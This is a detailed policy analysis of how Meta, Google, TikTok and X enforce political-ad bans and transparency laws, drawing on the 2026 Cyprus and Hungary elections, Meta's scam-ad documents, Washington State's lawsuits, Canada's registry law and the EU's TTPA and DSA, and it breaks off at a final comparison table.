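*EU Political Ad Rules Leave Elections Open to Foreign Manipulation* (Carolan, 2026) describes a study of ads for Cyprus's parliamentary election on 24 May 2026. Michael Sirivianos and Andreas Andreou, researchers in Cyprus, did the study for the Mediterranean Digital Media Observatory (MedDMO), part of the EDMO network. They started with the official list of 753 candidates, then used machine-learning tools to search the ad libraries of Meta, Google and TikTok for ads that named a candidate or party, whatever kind of advertiser placed them. The search covered ads from the date in October 2025 when the TTPA took full effect.

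This approach can find anonymous advertisers, which a search of candidates' own pages would miss. It can't find political ads that don't name anyone, and it may pick up ads that mention a candidate for non-political reasons. The researchers could not get the data they needed from X. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) reports that X does not allow political ads in the EU.

| | Meta | TikTok | Google |
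|---|---|---|---|
| Banned ads found | At least 2,457 | 887 | 15 |
| Who bought them | Candidates' official accounts and anonymous pages, among others | 67 advertisers, covering all 15 registered parties | One advertiser |
| Removals without the researchers' help | Under 1% of ads while they were active | One in the first 220 days | Not reported |
| Removals after a meeting with the researchers | 687 notices within 30 hours | 631 within five days | Not reported |

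Candidates ran many of the ads on Meta openly, from their official accounts. One continued to advertise after 19 violations. The anonymous ads were fewer but more troubling. MedDMO's *Anonymous third-party paid political advertising in the Cyprus 2026 parliamentary elections* identifies five operations that ran more than 450 ads across the platforms. One spread invented poll results just before the vote, when Cypriot law bans the publication of polls.

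Malta voted six days after Cyprus. MedDMO's *Malta general election 2026* (2026) describes political ads that broke the platforms' rules as prevalent there too, but there are no figures to compare with those from Cyprus.

### Why removals in Cyprus jumped

The researchers met Meta through the Rapid Response System, which lets fact-checkers and other monitors report urgent problems to platforms during EU elections. Platforms that signed the EU's disinformation code have promised to take part, but FuJo, an Irish media research institute, points out that they don't have to act on the reports. In the 30 hours after the meeting, 687 takedown notices appeared in Meta's library. The previous record for a single day was about four.

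Meta was able to process hundreds of ads quickly once it knew about them. It is less certain that Meta could have found them without help, because the researchers had already done the searching and Meta may have just worked through their results. But the search was not especially demanding. Two people did it in about a month each, using only the public ad libraries. Meta has better data and could have used the same list of candidates.

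The number of ads was manageable too, as the 2,457 ads on Meta averaged about eleven a day between October and the election. A search by name would also have returned false matches, such as businesses that share a candidate's surname, but a small team could have read the results. The most likely explanation for the low removal rate is that Meta put little effort into looking for political ads in Cyprus.

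The jump has other possible explanations. Meta may have accepted the researchers' judgement without checking each ad, particularly as the European Commission was also involved. That would have made removal much faster than normal review but risked taking down legitimate ads. Nobody has published an estimate of how many of the 687 notices were mistakes. Meta may also have put more staff on the election as it approached. It answered reports fastest on election day in Hungary, so removals in Cyprus might have risen somewhat even without the meeting.

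Coincidence probably doesn't explain all of it, because TikTok's removals jumped in the same way. MedDMO's *Ex-post analysis of the Rapid Response System* concludes that direct contact sped up the platforms' responses considerably compared with ordinary reporting.

The jump probably protected few voters. If the under-1% figure covers the whole campaign, Meta removed fewer than 25 of the 2,457 ads while they were running. In that case, it must have added nearly all of the 687 notices to ads that had already finished. Political Capital saw the same thing in Hungary, where some ads were labelled political only after they had stopped running. Late notices correct the public record, and they could help Meta identify repeat offenders if it chose to act on them.

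### Checking the ad or the advertiser

In Cyprus and Hungary, Meta mostly enforced its ban ad by ad. It asked buyers in Cyprus whether their ads were political but did not check whether the buyers were candidates. Liberties (2026) found that Meta's decisions in Hungary usually depended on an ad's content and rarely on who had bought it.

In the 2020–21 audit of Meta, the 75 pages with the most flagged ads all continued to advertise afterwards. Only 22 of them began declaring a larger share of their ads, and for 12 of those the improvement was short-lived. Of the pages with a flagged ad, 3.3% later disappeared from Facebook, compared with 7.2% of all pages in the study, so being flagged does not seem to have put a page at much risk.

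Google verifies the identity behind each advertising account, which the Cypriot researchers thought had "substantially constrained political-advertiser entry". They found just one advertiser breaking Google's ban, with 15 ads in categories such as "Arts & Entertainment".

The comparison favours Google, but the counts of 2,457 ads against Google's 15 overstate the difference. Google's library omits banned ads and is hard to search, so outsiders would struggle to find an anonymous advertiser there. Cypriot candidates may also have already preferred Facebook. Identity checks help only if the company treats the advertiser as political. In Hungary, Google knew the advertiser was the Prime Minister's Cabinet Office and still ran the ads.

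Advertiser-level enforcement would work best against people who advertise under their own names. Meta could have compared its advertisers with the official list of candidates in Cyprus and suspended NEM long before its 183rd ad. Such enforcement would be less effective against anonymous operators, who can quickly open new pages. Some of those in Cyprus replaced their accounts after the platforms acted against them.

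To stop such operators, a platform has to check identities before the first ad runs. Until the ban, Meta required this check for political advertisers in the EU, but not for other advertisers. After the ban, every political advertiser was posing as a non-political one, and so did not have to pass the check. In Hungary, a Facebook profile created on 30 March 2026 under the name "Spingler Károly", with a photograph of a Russian businessman, bought at least 34 ads within days. At least 6.8 million users saw them before Meta removed many of them, according to *Hungary’s Online Political Advertising Market in Transition*.

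More than half of Meta's US flags in the 2020–21 audit were wrong, so suspending every page after one flag would have punished many ordinary businesses. Le Pochat and colleagues recommended temporary restrictions for advertisers who break the rules repeatedly, which would clearly cover a candidate with 19 violations.

### Fewer political ads, but many missed violations

A ban can greatly reduce political advertising even if the platform catches few violations. Suppose advertisers would normally buy 1,000 political ads in a month. After a ban they buy 100, none of them declared as political, and the platform removes ten. Political advertising has fallen by at least 90%, even though the platform missed 90% of the violations.

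Political ad spending on Meta probably fell in Hungary during the ban. Political advertisers spent about €1.8 million a month on Meta just before it began, while NEM's recorded spending during the ban averaged roughly €36,000 a month. NEM was only one advertiser and its figure is a minimum, but the others would have had to spend about 50 times that amount to restore the old total. No similar estimate is possible for Cyprus, because the research there counted ads only after the ban began.

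Meta caught under 1% of the violating ads in Cyprus, 10% of those from Fidesz candidates in January and 84% of NEM's. Much of the difference comes from what researchers counted. The Cypriot figure covers only ads that Meta stopped while they were running, whereas the NEM figure includes any that Meta eventually classified as political. NEM also attracted a lot of press coverage, which may have made Meta watch it more closely. The Cypriot measure is more relevant to voters, since an ad has usually had its effect by the time it ends.

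People in Hungary disagree about whether the ban did more good than harm. According to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), journalists at Lakmusz consider it a net benefit because it severely disrupted Fidesz's propaganda. *Hungary's Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* argues that attempts to influence voters did not decline but moved to places where they were harder to trace, including proxy pages, fake accounts and paid influencers. Both can be right, since paid political ads can become rarer while the remaining ones become more deceptive.

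The Lakmusz argument depends on who was advertising before the ban. Fidesz and its allies had bought most of the ads, so they had the most to lose, even though they were behind much of the evasion. By early December, NEM had spent about half as much on ads that Meta removed as Tisza had spent on all its political ads there in the first nine months of 2025. In a country where the parties started with similar budgets, a ban with the same gaps would have favored whichever party was most willing to break it.

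## Did enforcement survive when it cost the companies something?

Political ads bring in well under 1% of revenue at Meta and Google, so neither company would have lost much income by blocking undeclared ones. But enforcement also requires a platform to pay reviewers, check identities and sometimes block legitimate customers. Internal documents indicate that Meta limited those costs when it dealt with scam ads. No similar documents about political ads seem to have surfaced, though Meta neglected several cheap ways of catching undeclared ones. Google has kept an expensive promise to verify its advertisers.

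### The pages Facebook flagged most often

The 75 pages with the most flagged ads in the 2020–21 audit all kept advertising, and 48 of them hardly ever declared an ad as political. Facebook often removed a steady stream of their ads without getting them to declare more ads as political. Le Pochat and colleagues concluded that the most frequent offenders faced no lasting restriction.

Facebook may have been lenient with the 48 pages because they were good customers, or because its staff knew the flags were unreliable, but the reason is harder to establish. More than half of Facebook's US flags were wrong. Pages with many flags also generally bought many ads, so they could collect flags even if Facebook objected to only a small share of their ads. News aggregators ran 39 of the 48 pages, and the researchers thought these aggregators probably did not qualify for Facebook's exemption for news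 publishers.

Many of the smaller offenders may not have known they were breaking a rule. Facebook flagged ads on 13,900 pages, and 7,535 of those never declared a political ad during the study. Of the 458 flagged pages that later disappeared, 373 had placed new ads after their last removal, so Facebook rarely shut pages down immediately. Flagged pages disappeared less often than pages in general (3.3% against 7.2%), but the comparison is imperfect because the general figure includes about 50,800 pages that ran no ads during the study, and people are more likely to delete a page they no longer use.

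The money at stake was small. Le Pochat and colleagues estimate that advertisers spent between $12.2 million and $20.7 million on the flagged ads, and between $4.6 million and $9.2 million on the ones Facebook missed. Even the higher figures total about $30 million over seven months, compared with the $5 billion the FTC fined the company in 2019.

### Five gaps in Facebook's enforcement

Le Pochat and colleagues attribute the failures to five gaps:

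| Gap | What they found | What they recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Automated review seemed to ignore obvious signs, such as a page that listed itself under "Politician" | Watch pages in political categories more closely |
| Consequences | Advertisers with many flags kept buying ads, even during the 2020 pause | Restrict repeat offenders, at least temporarily |
| Consistency | Facebook missed a larger share of political pages' ads outside the US | Work with local regulators and organisations, and require declarations in every country |
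| Clarity | The rules were ambiguous and scattered across many web pages | Simplify them and put them in one place |
| Transparency | Missed ads vanished from the library, and wrongly flagged ones cluttered it | Archive every ad and explain each flag |

Some of these problems would have cost much more to fix than others. Building local expertise in dozens of countries requires hiring and retaining staff. Checking page categories requires very little, because Facebook already required politicians to declare every ad and could have blocked any undeclared ad from a page that identified itself as a politician's. The researchers point out that catching every ad from clearly political pages would have reduced their count of missed ads to zero. Some campaigns would have changed their page category to avoid the check, but Facebook would still have caught undeclared ads from those that didn't.

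### What political ads are worth

In October 2019 Zuckerberg told investors that politicians' ads would bring in less than 0.5% of Facebook's revenue, and that the FTC fine had cost more than ten times as much (Engadget, *Mark Zuckerberg still won't ban 'political' ads from Facebook*, 2019). Facebook said political and issue ads together made up less than 5% of its ad revenue (Axios, *Twitter casts itself as the anti-Facebook*, 2019). Both figures are upper limits, and the second covers many more advertisers.

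Later spending data gives a better estimate. The table below compares the Brennan Center's spending totals for the 2024 US election cycle with the annual revenue of Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet. The revenue figures come from Meta (2026) and Verdict, respectively.

| Company | US political ads, January 2023 to 9 November 2024 | Total revenue in 2024 | Political ads as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
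| Meta | More than $1 billion | $164.5 billion | About 0.6% |
| Google | $846 million | $350 billion | About 0.2% |
| X | $24 million | Not public | Unknown |

The percentages compare nearly two years of spending on political ads with one year of revenue, which inflates them. They also leave out political ads in other countries and any that the companies failed to identify, which has the opposite effect. Even with those ads included, political ads are unlikely to be a large part of either business.

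Twitter gave up even less when it banned political ads in 2019. It had earned under $3 million from them during the 2018 midterms, while its annual revenue was about $3 billion. "The reward here is much greater [than the risk]," the analyst Ronald Josey said in Fortune (2019). Twitter's ban is therefore poor evidence that a company will keep a rule when it becomes expensive, and so is Meta's pre-election freeze, which lets existing ads keep running.

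### Meta's internal documents on scam ads

Scam ads bring in much more. In late 2024 Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods would earn it about $16 billion that year, or 10% of its revenue. The projection comes from internal Meta documents that Reuters reported on in November and December 2025, in investigations collected in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

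Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. Below that threshold, it charged suspected scammers more for their ads. It would block a small advertiser only after at least eight flags for financial fraud, while some of the biggest spenders could collect more than 500 strikes and keep advertising. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue, about $135 million. That limit included revenue lost from legitimate ads blocked by mistake as well as from scams.

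Meta disputes much of this. Its spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that the documents gave a "selective view", that the 10% estimate included many legitimate ads, and that the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He also said the higher prices were meant to make scammers less competitive, and that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue. Another Meta employee, Rima Amin, said real scams "might" have accounted for 3–4% of revenue, according to The Media Leader's *Meta admits revenue from fraud and scam ads ‘might’ have accounted for* (2026). That would still be at least $5 billion.

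A high threshold can be reasonable for a ban that might ruin an honest business, and large advertisers will collect more mistaken flags because they run more ads. But neither reason easily justifies allowing 500 strikes, particularly when Meta could have had someone review the account long before then.

Meta's treatment of Chinese advertisers is more revealing. In the second half of 2024, a dedicated team cut the share of Meta's Chinese ad revenue that came from scams and other banned content from 19% to 9%. According to a document from late that year, Meta asked the team to pause after a change of strategy and "follow-up from Zuck". Meta disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%, reversing most of the improvement. Stone said that the team had always been temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

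The documents also describe how Meta responded when Japanese regulators searched its Ad Library for scams. Staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people were using, ran the same searches and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. They aimed to make such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Stone replied that this was not misleading because Meta also removed the ads from its platforms. The removals protect some users, but they make the library a less reliable guide to the scams that remain. Researchers who search for undeclared political ads by keyword could face the same problem.

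### From scam ads to political ads

The documents contain a good deal of evidence about how Meta weighs enforcement against revenue, and scam ads and political ads share some practical problems. A banned scammer can come back with a new account, just as the anonymous political pages in Hungary and Cyprus did. Some ads are both scam and political ads, since some scams use politicians' names. In April 2025, Meta's staff found $250,000 worth of cryptocurrency scam ads from an account that claimed to belong to Canada's prime minister. One document included the comment "Current policies would not flag this account!" Stone said that Meta had removed the ads for other reasons.

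The financial incentives for removing undeclared political ads are different, though. Meta loses the sale when it removes a scam, but a political advertiser can usually declare a removed ad and run it again, so Meta may keep the money. A ban on political ads takes away that option, but the sums are still small. The political ads that Le Pochat and colleagues counted as missed were worth at most $9.2 million, less than 7% of the $135 million that Meta's team could forgo in half a year. A limit of that size would not have stopped Facebook from removing all of them, unless action against scams had already used it up.

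It is plausible that Meta skimped on enforcing its political-ad rules, but the scam documents are weak evidence that it did so to keep political advertisers' money. If it did skimp, it was more likely to save money on staff and systems.

### New owners and smaller teams

In a statement published by AdExchanger, Jack Dorsey defended Twitter's ban on principle, arguing that people spread a political message by choosing to follow an account or retweet it, and that money should not interfere with that choice. When the company began to relax the ban in January 2023, it appealed to a different principle, that "cause-based advertising can facilitate public conversation around important topics".

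Musk also had a commercial motive for bringing back political ads. The Washington Post analysis in the Press Herald lists their return, along with paid subscriptions, among the changes he made to raise revenue. By December 2023 the ads had brought in about $4.7 million, which was more than Twitter had made from the 2018 midterms but very little for a company of its size. Politics may also have mattered, since Trump and Senator Ted Cruz had attacked the ban as an assault on free speech, and Musk favoured a hands-off approach to what people posted. The ban had never cost Twitter much, but an owner who disagreed with it still ended it.

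Musk laid off about half of Twitter's staff within weeks of buying the company. In October 2023, two months after X let candidates advertise again, Representative Adam Schiff challenged Musk over cuts to its election teams. No one seems to have measured how many undeclared political ads the company caught before and after the cuts. Understaffing could explain the gaps and late updates in X's file of political ads, but so could indifference.

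Meta reduced its safety work as well. By early 2023 it had laid off the whole team that handled advertisers' concerns about misuse of their brands, according to the documents Reuters obtained. Meta was putting so much into virtual reality and AI that it told safety staff to limit their use of computing power and "keep the lights on". Stone said the company had since greatly increased the number of people working on scam ads.

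In January 2025 Meta loosened its moderation of ordinary posts. It ended its US fact-checking programme and said its automated systems would concentrate on serious violations such as terrorism and fraud, while many lesser ones would wait until a user reported them. Zuckerberg acknowledged that Meta would miss more harmful material, but said it would also remove fewer innocent posts. Meta kept its political-ad rules in place. Its poor results in Hungary and Cyprus came after these changes, but the changes can't be the main cause, because a year earlier AI Forensics had found Meta acting on less than 5% of undeclared political ads in the EU.

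### Rules that companies kept at a cost

Google provides the best evidence against the claim that voluntary rules give way under financial pressure. In 2020 it announced that it would gradually verify all its advertisers, and by 2025 it said it had verified more than 90% of them. Meta estimated that doing the same would cost it about $2 billion, and that blocking unverified advertisers could also cost it up to 4.8% of its revenue. If Google's costs were even a fraction of that, its promise was far more expensive to keep than Twitter's ban. An internal Meta review in April 2025 concluded that it was easier to advertise scams on Meta's platforms than on Google.

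PPC Land reports that Google suspended 39 million advertiser accounts in 2024, up from 12.7 million in 2023. These suspensions are weaker evidence that Google was willing to lose money, because many of those accounts may never have bought an ad.

Meta began checking the identities of political advertisers in 2018. Rob Leathern, who oversaw the checks, told Reuters that some staff believed Meta would extend them to all advertisers. Meta's documents indicate that it could have done so in any country in less than six weeks. Instead, it chose a "reactive only" approach, accepting universal verification only where the law required it. Staff planned to announce a voluntary programme in 2025, but Meta's leaders changed their minds.

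In March 2026, after the Reuters investigations, Meta (2026) promised that verified advertisers would account for 90% of its ad revenue by the end of the year, up from 70%. This is an advance, and it will probably cost Meta some business. But a share of revenue is an odd target for a safety measure, since an anonymous page can do harm without spending much. Meta expects the other 10% to come from low-risk businesses, such as a neighbourhood ice cream shop, but a page like Dog Adventures could look just as harmless.

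In October 2026 Rhode Island became the first US state to sue Meta over scam ads, according to the state Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*. The state alleges that Meta knowingly exposed people to fraud because the ads were profitable.

### Unwilling or unable?

Weak enforcement also has innocent explanations. Meta's definition of a social issue is vague enough that experts disagree about it. Meta reviews ads in many languages, and so many of them that even a low error rate produces thousands of mistakes. It also has reason to avoid removing too much, because its filters have blocked public health messages about COVID-19 and vaccines. In the 2020–21 audit, Facebook reversed 1,413 of its own removals.

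Meta made a related argument in a lawsuit over scam ads, saying that its terms of service do not promise the "impossible task" of shielding users from all misleading content, according to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026). MediaPost's *Facebook Users To Court* (2026) reports that Facebook users told a federal appeals court that Meta "has the capacity" to keep scammers off the platform. Both claims could be true, because Meta may be unable to stop every bad ad but still able to stop many more than it does.

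A low recall figure doesn't show how hard a company tried, because it may reflect a difficult task rather than little effort. Ads that Meta could have identified from information it already had are more useful evidence. It had the tax numbers of Brazilian candidates and a record of pages that declared every ad until the 2020 pause and none afterwards. Silva and colleagues also found that some advertisers in Brazil's 2018 election included the disclaimer required by election law but did not declare the ads to Facebook. A search for the legal wording could have found these ads without anyone judging what counts as political.

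Facebook caught an even smaller share of undeclared ads from obviously political pages in the US than it did worldwide, so language is a poor excuse for missing them. Treating these pages more strictly would also have put few ordinary businesses at risk. Meta probably missed ads from known candidates and copies of ads it had already removed mainly because it didn't try hard enough. Difficulty better explains its failures with issue ads and with anonymous advertisers who disguise what they are doing.

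Sudden improvements in enforcement also suggest that a company could have acted earlier, because companies rarely become much more capable overnight. In Cyprus, Meta suddenly removed many ads after meeting with researchers, but the researchers had already found those ads. Taiwan is stronger evidence because Meta had to do the work itself. Regulators there told Meta to verify all advertisers or pay $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. Staff calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's entire profit in Taiwan, and Meta rushed to verify advertisers before the deadline. It could have done so earlier but had not thought it worth the money.

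Internal records would be the best evidence. They could show whether anyone at Meta proposed checking candidates' names or page categories, what it would have cost, and why the company decided against it. Reuters obtained similar records about scam ads, but none about political ads are public.

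## Did legal duties do better than voluntary rules?

In Taiwan, the threat of fines made Meta verify advertisers it had not previously thought worth verifying. Laws on political ads have had more mixed results. They have given outsiders more data and a way to penalise companies that withhold it, but Google and Meta have repeatedly responded by announcing that they would stop selling the ads. After a 2018 law in Canada, Google stopped selling political ads there, while Meta continued. In Washington State, both companies announced bans but kept running some political ads, and paid penalties for disclosing too little about them. In 2025, both stopped selling political ads in the EU within three weeks of a new law taking full effect.

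### What Washington's law requires

Washington State voters passed a campaign disclosure law in 1972. It requires anyone who sells political ads in the state, including local print shops, to keep records of them and let the public inspect those records. In 2018 the state's regulator, the Public Disclosure Commission, specified how the law applies to online platforms. According to the Washington Supreme Court's *State of Washington v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), a platform must disclose who paid for each ad, the payer's address, the exact cost, when and how the buyer paid, which groups the ad targeted and reached, and how many times it appeared. The platform can publish this information online or send it to anyone who asks, now within two business days.

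Meta's Ad Library covers much of the list, but it gives spending and views only as ranges and leaves out street addresses, payment details and the precise audience. Under its voluntary rules, Meta can decide that this is enough. In Washington, a person who gets an incomplete answer can complain to the commission, and a court can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation and triple the total if the violations were intentional.

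The first cases began when Eli Sanders, an editor at the Seattle newspaper The Stranger, took a letter to Google's and Facebook's local offices asking about ads in the 2017 city elections. Neither company provided any of the required information, according to the Washington State Office of the Attorney General. The state sued both in June 2018, and that December each agreed to pay $200,000 plus legal costs. Twitter paid $100,000 in 2020 for failing to keep records of ads it had sold since 2012.

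### Two bans that leaked

Google stopped taking ads for Washington's state and local elections during the first lawsuit, and Facebook did the same on 28 December 2018. The state had not asked either company to do so. Ads got through both bans, and outsiders know roughly how many because Washington's campaigns report their own spending to the state. Investigators could compare those reports with what the companies had announced, but nobody could make that comparison for Google's ads in Hungary.

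The Washington State Office of the Attorney General said that 57 candidates and committees reported 188 payments, totaling $461,334, for ads on Google's networks from June 2018 to early 2021. The office put this at about a third of the ad spending in its first case against Google, which went back to 2013. Those figures imply that yearly spending fell by only about a third, from roughly $260,000 to $170,000. The estimate is rough, because the two periods contain different elections and campaigns would probably have spent more each year without the ban. Still, it is rare outside evidence of how one of Google's bans worked, and it is much less favorable to Google than the 15 ads that researchers found in Cyprus. Google may have improved since, as it only began verifying all its advertisers in 2020.

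Facebook also ran political ads despite its ban. The Washington State Office of the Attorney General found that at least 171 committees paid the company at least $525,000 between November 2018 and April 2020. The state could punish Google and Facebook for the missing records but not for breaking their own bans, which were voluntary. The law on records applies to any political ad a company runs, even by mistake.

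Google settled the second case in 2021 for about $424,000, which was less than the campaigns had reported spending on Google ads. It accepted that it had not complied with the law but still disputed that the law applied to it.

### The $24.66 million penalty against Meta

Meta fought its second case, and in October 2022 a judge imposed the maximum penalty. Meta had given incomplete information for 411 ads, the judge found, and each counted twice because more than one person had asked about it. That made 822 violations at $10,000 each, or $8.22 million. The judge found the violations intentional and tripled the penalty to $24.66 million. Legal costs, also tripled, brought the total to $35.2 million. According to the Washington Public Disclosure Commission's *Washington state Supreme Court affirms $25M judgment against Facebook* (2026), the penalty is believed to be the largest for campaign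 finance violations in US history. The total is about 67 times the amount the state could show committees had paid Facebook for ads after its ban, but Meta took in that much every two hours in 2024.

The state Supreme Court upheld the judgment on 18 June 2026, though its nine justices split into three groups of three. Six agreed that Meta had broken a valid law. There was no majority on the $24.66 million penalty, so it stood. Three justices wanted to keep it. Another three wanted to count each ad once, however many people had asked about it, which would have roughly halved the penalty. The last three thought the penalty was unconstitutionally large and wanted a trial on how heavily the law burdened Meta.

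On 13 November 2026, Meta asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case. Law360's *Meta Wins Stay Of Wash. Ad Case Amid High Court Cert. Bid* reports that a state judge has paused the order requiring "full compliance" while that request is pending. The state still can't enforce the order, eight years after Facebook's first settlement.

Meta's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026) argues that the law makes it "financially irrational" to carry political ads and so suppresses political speech. Only three people requested information from Meta under the law between 2018 and 2021, and Meta gave them most of it. Meta also relies on a federal appeals court's decision against a similar Maryland law, although that court limited its ruling to news publishers. In the Washington courts, Meta also argued that the ban hurts small campaigns most because they depend on cheap, targeted ads.

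The cost of compliance is unclear. The state's expert estimated that adding a Washington section to the Ad Library would cost about $200,000. Meta's expert replied that someone would have to keep reviewing ads to find all the political ones, but did not estimate the cost of doing so. That objection has some merit, because Facebook has missed many undeclared political ads elsewhere. But it doesn't explain why Meta withheld details of ads already in its library. Meta admitted that it collects this information in the ordinary course of business, and conceded at the final hearing that it could comply. The trial judge's explanation was that "they don't want to let the public see how the sausage is made".

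The small number of requests is also a weak argument against the law, because one journalist can report a single answer to thousands of readers. But Washington may not need a sponsor's street address or payment method to inform voters, and requiring fewer details would have given Meta less reason to leave.

### Canada: Facebook complied and Google left

Canada passed its law in December 2018. Blakes' *Canada's New Registry Requirements for Online Political Ads Take Effect June 2019* (2019) explains that online platforms had to publish a registry of political ads from 30 June 2019 until the federal election that October. A platform that failed to keep one could be fined, and its staff could be jailed.

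Google announced in March 2019 that it would not take the ads. Its representatives told a parliamentary committee that Google was withdrawing to comply with the law, not refusing to comply (House of Commons of Canada, *ETHI Committee Meeting*, 2019). Google sells many ads that appear on other companies' websites. When a reader opens a page, advertisers bid automatically and the winning ad appears within a fraction of a second, so the website's owner doesn't immediately know which ad ran. The law required each site to keep its own registry of political ads and update it the same day, so Google would have had to build a system that sent every publisher a copy of each political ad in time.

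This difficulty is real, though smaller for Facebook, which runs most of its ads on its own services. But it does not explain why Google also withdrew from Search and YouTube, where it both sells and publishes the ads. Google's other objections, which had to justify that withdrawal, were that same-day updates were too fast and that ads about political issues were too hard to identify. Committee members were unimpressed, because Facebook had managed to set up a registry. When one of them asked whether Google would return for the following election, its representatives would not commit. *Google to ban political ads ahead of federal election* (Schwartz, 2019) reports that the minister responsible said the decision seemed to have been made "for business reasons".

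Facebook's head of public policy in Canada told CBC News that the company had also had "a serious discussion" about banning political ads, according to *Most of Canada's top websites won't post federal election ads this year*, a CBC report reprinted by Milenio Stadium. CBC found that only three of the country's 20 most popular sites took political ads and set up registries: Facebook, Instagram and CBC's own site. That figure exaggerates the law's effect, since some of the 20, such as two banks' websites, never carried outside advertising. *Twitter bans pre-election political advertising* (The Wire Report, 2019) says Twitter stopped taking political ads before the campaign and planned to resume, with a registry, once the campaign began.

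The law seems to have worked on Facebook, the company that stayed. In *Who Targets Me*, Clifton van der Linden studied Facebook ads from the 2019 campaign and concluded that Facebook had complied. All the ads the study collected from registered political groups were in the registry, and it found no party ads during the blackout period. That is a better result than most audits of Facebook's voluntary rules found. However, registered groups are the easiest political advertisers to recognise, so the result is little evidence about advertisers who were trying to hide.

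Lack of time in 2019 only partly explains Google's withdrawal. Google also banned political ads in Ontario during regulated election periods from August 2021, and its *Update to Political Content policy (August 2024)* (2024) did much the same for British Columbia's campaign period.

### The EU's voluntary code

The EU started with voluntary commitments. In 2018, Facebook, Google and Twitter signed its Code of Practice on Disinformation and promised to make political advertising transparent before the 2019 European elections. A stronger version followed in 2022. Meyer notes that ten of its 44 commitments dealt with political and issue ads, covering definitions, labels, identity checks, archives and search tools for researchers.

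The code's signatories had committed to adopting a common definition of political advertising, but they had not done so by the 2024 European elections. Meta's definition still included social issues, while Google's did not. Nobody could fine either company for this, because the code was voluntary.

On 1 July 2025 the EU turned the code into a "code of conduct" under the DSA, so auditors can check whether signatories keep their commitments. The change came too late for political ads, because Google stopped selling them in the EU 12 weeks later and Meta two weeks after that. A company that accepts no political ads has none to label, explain or archive, so both companies avoided most of the ten commitments without breaking them. They still have to say clearly whether they allow political ads and to treat such ads consistently. Meta's uneven removals in Hungary and Cyprus appear to conflict with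 the requirement of consistency.

### The fine on X

X left the voluntary code in 2023, but the DSA still applied to it as long as it operated in the EU. On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million in its first non-compliance decision under the act. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) lists three breaches: X sold blue checkmarks that misled users about who was behind an account, its ad library was not transparent or reliable enough, and it obstructed researchers who wanted public data. Only the second breach concerned advertising, so the €120 million was not a penalty for the ad library alone.

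The Commission found that some of the information in X's European ad library was wrong (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). X still did better under this legal duty than under its own promise. Mozilla had found all 100 of its sample ads in the European library, whereas X's voluntary US file had at first covered about 2% of the revenue. This comparison slightly overstates the law's advantage, because the European library covers all ads, so X does not have to work out which ones are political.

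The Commission enforced the DSA slowly. The law's strictest rules covered X from 2023, and Goodwin's *EC Issues First Non-Compliance Fine Under the DSA* dates the formal proceedings to December of that year. The Commission didn't reach a decision until after the 2024 European elections. X then had 90 working days, until about April 2026, to submit a plan for repairing the library, and only after that would the Commission set a deadline for the repairs.

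### Why Google and Meta left the EU market

The TTPA goes further than the DSA because it deals specifically with political ads. It covers paid messages by or for a political actor, unless they are purely private or commercial. It also covers messages from anyone else that are likely and intended to influence an election, a referendum or the making of a law, at any level from local councils to the EU. An environmental charity's ad for a new recycling law would qualify. Platforms must label these ads and disclose the sponsor, the cost and the targeting, among other things.

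The law also restricts targeting. Who Targets Me's *Meta and Google's Ad Ban Upends Political Campaigning in Europe* (2025) explains that platforms may not use sensitive personal data to profile the audience for political ads without each user's explicit permission. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide revenue, and each EU country has its own regulator.

Google announced its withdrawal in November 2024, citing "significant new operational challenges and legal uncertainties". It said the definition of political advertising was too broad for it to identify the ads reliably at scale. Meta cited an "untenable level of complexity and legal uncertainty" for advertisers and platforms (Sours, 2025, *Prohibiting Ads About Social Issues, Elections or Politics*).

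Google's complaint about the definition is the weaker part of the companies' case. Google still has to identify political ads to ban them, and Meyer points out that withdrawing did not remove the problem. Google's *Update to Political Content policy (September 2025)* (2025) asks advertisers to declare whether they intend to run political ads and restricts those who say yes, so the ban depends on honest declarations much as the old system did. Google was short of time in Canada but not in the EU, which adopted its law in March 2024, 19 months before the law took full effect.

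The objection to the targeting rules is more convincing. Meta's systems use large amounts of personal data to decide who sees an ad, and Who Targets Me interprets the company's position as being that it can't guarantee none of this data is sensitive. Asking hundreds of millions of people for permission would be a lot of trouble for a small line of business. The largest possible fine for Meta, 6% of its 2024 revenue, would also be nearly $10 billion. That is about a thousand times the €8.7 million that the parties in Meyer's study spent on Meta and Google combined in the two months before the 2024 European elections. A regulator would be unlikely to impose the maximum for a few mislabelled ads, but a cautious lawyer could easily advise leaving the political-ad business.

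Who Targets Me expects the withdrawals to hurt local candidates, charities and public health campaigns most, because few of them can attract much attention without paying for it.

According to *Hungary's Online Political Advertising Market in Transition*, the Commission's DSA guidelines on elections do not treat banning political ads as risk-free, and they call for effective measures against manipulation whether or not a platform sells the ads. So Google and Meta may have avoided most of the TTPA's duties by banning political ads, but they still have to deal with people who get around the bans.

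### A law without a regulator

The TTPA also places duties on political ad buyers and leaves enforcement to each country. Hungary still had no working authority to enforce these duties during the campaign for its April 2026 election, so the candidates and anonymous pages that advertised on Facebook despite Meta's ban faced no real prospect of a penalty at home. Liberties urged the Commission to press national governments to appoint regulators and set penalties.

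Hungary's government had little reason to hurry, since Fidesz and its allies were responsible for much of the evasion. Washington State's regulator could pursue Meta partly because it already existed and had decades of experience and campaign records to check against. The European Commission had its own powers over Meta under the DSA, but its case against X had taken two years, far longer than Hungary's seven-week official campaign.

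### What the comparison can show

| Legal duty | Google | Meta | Twitter, later X |
|---|---|---|---|
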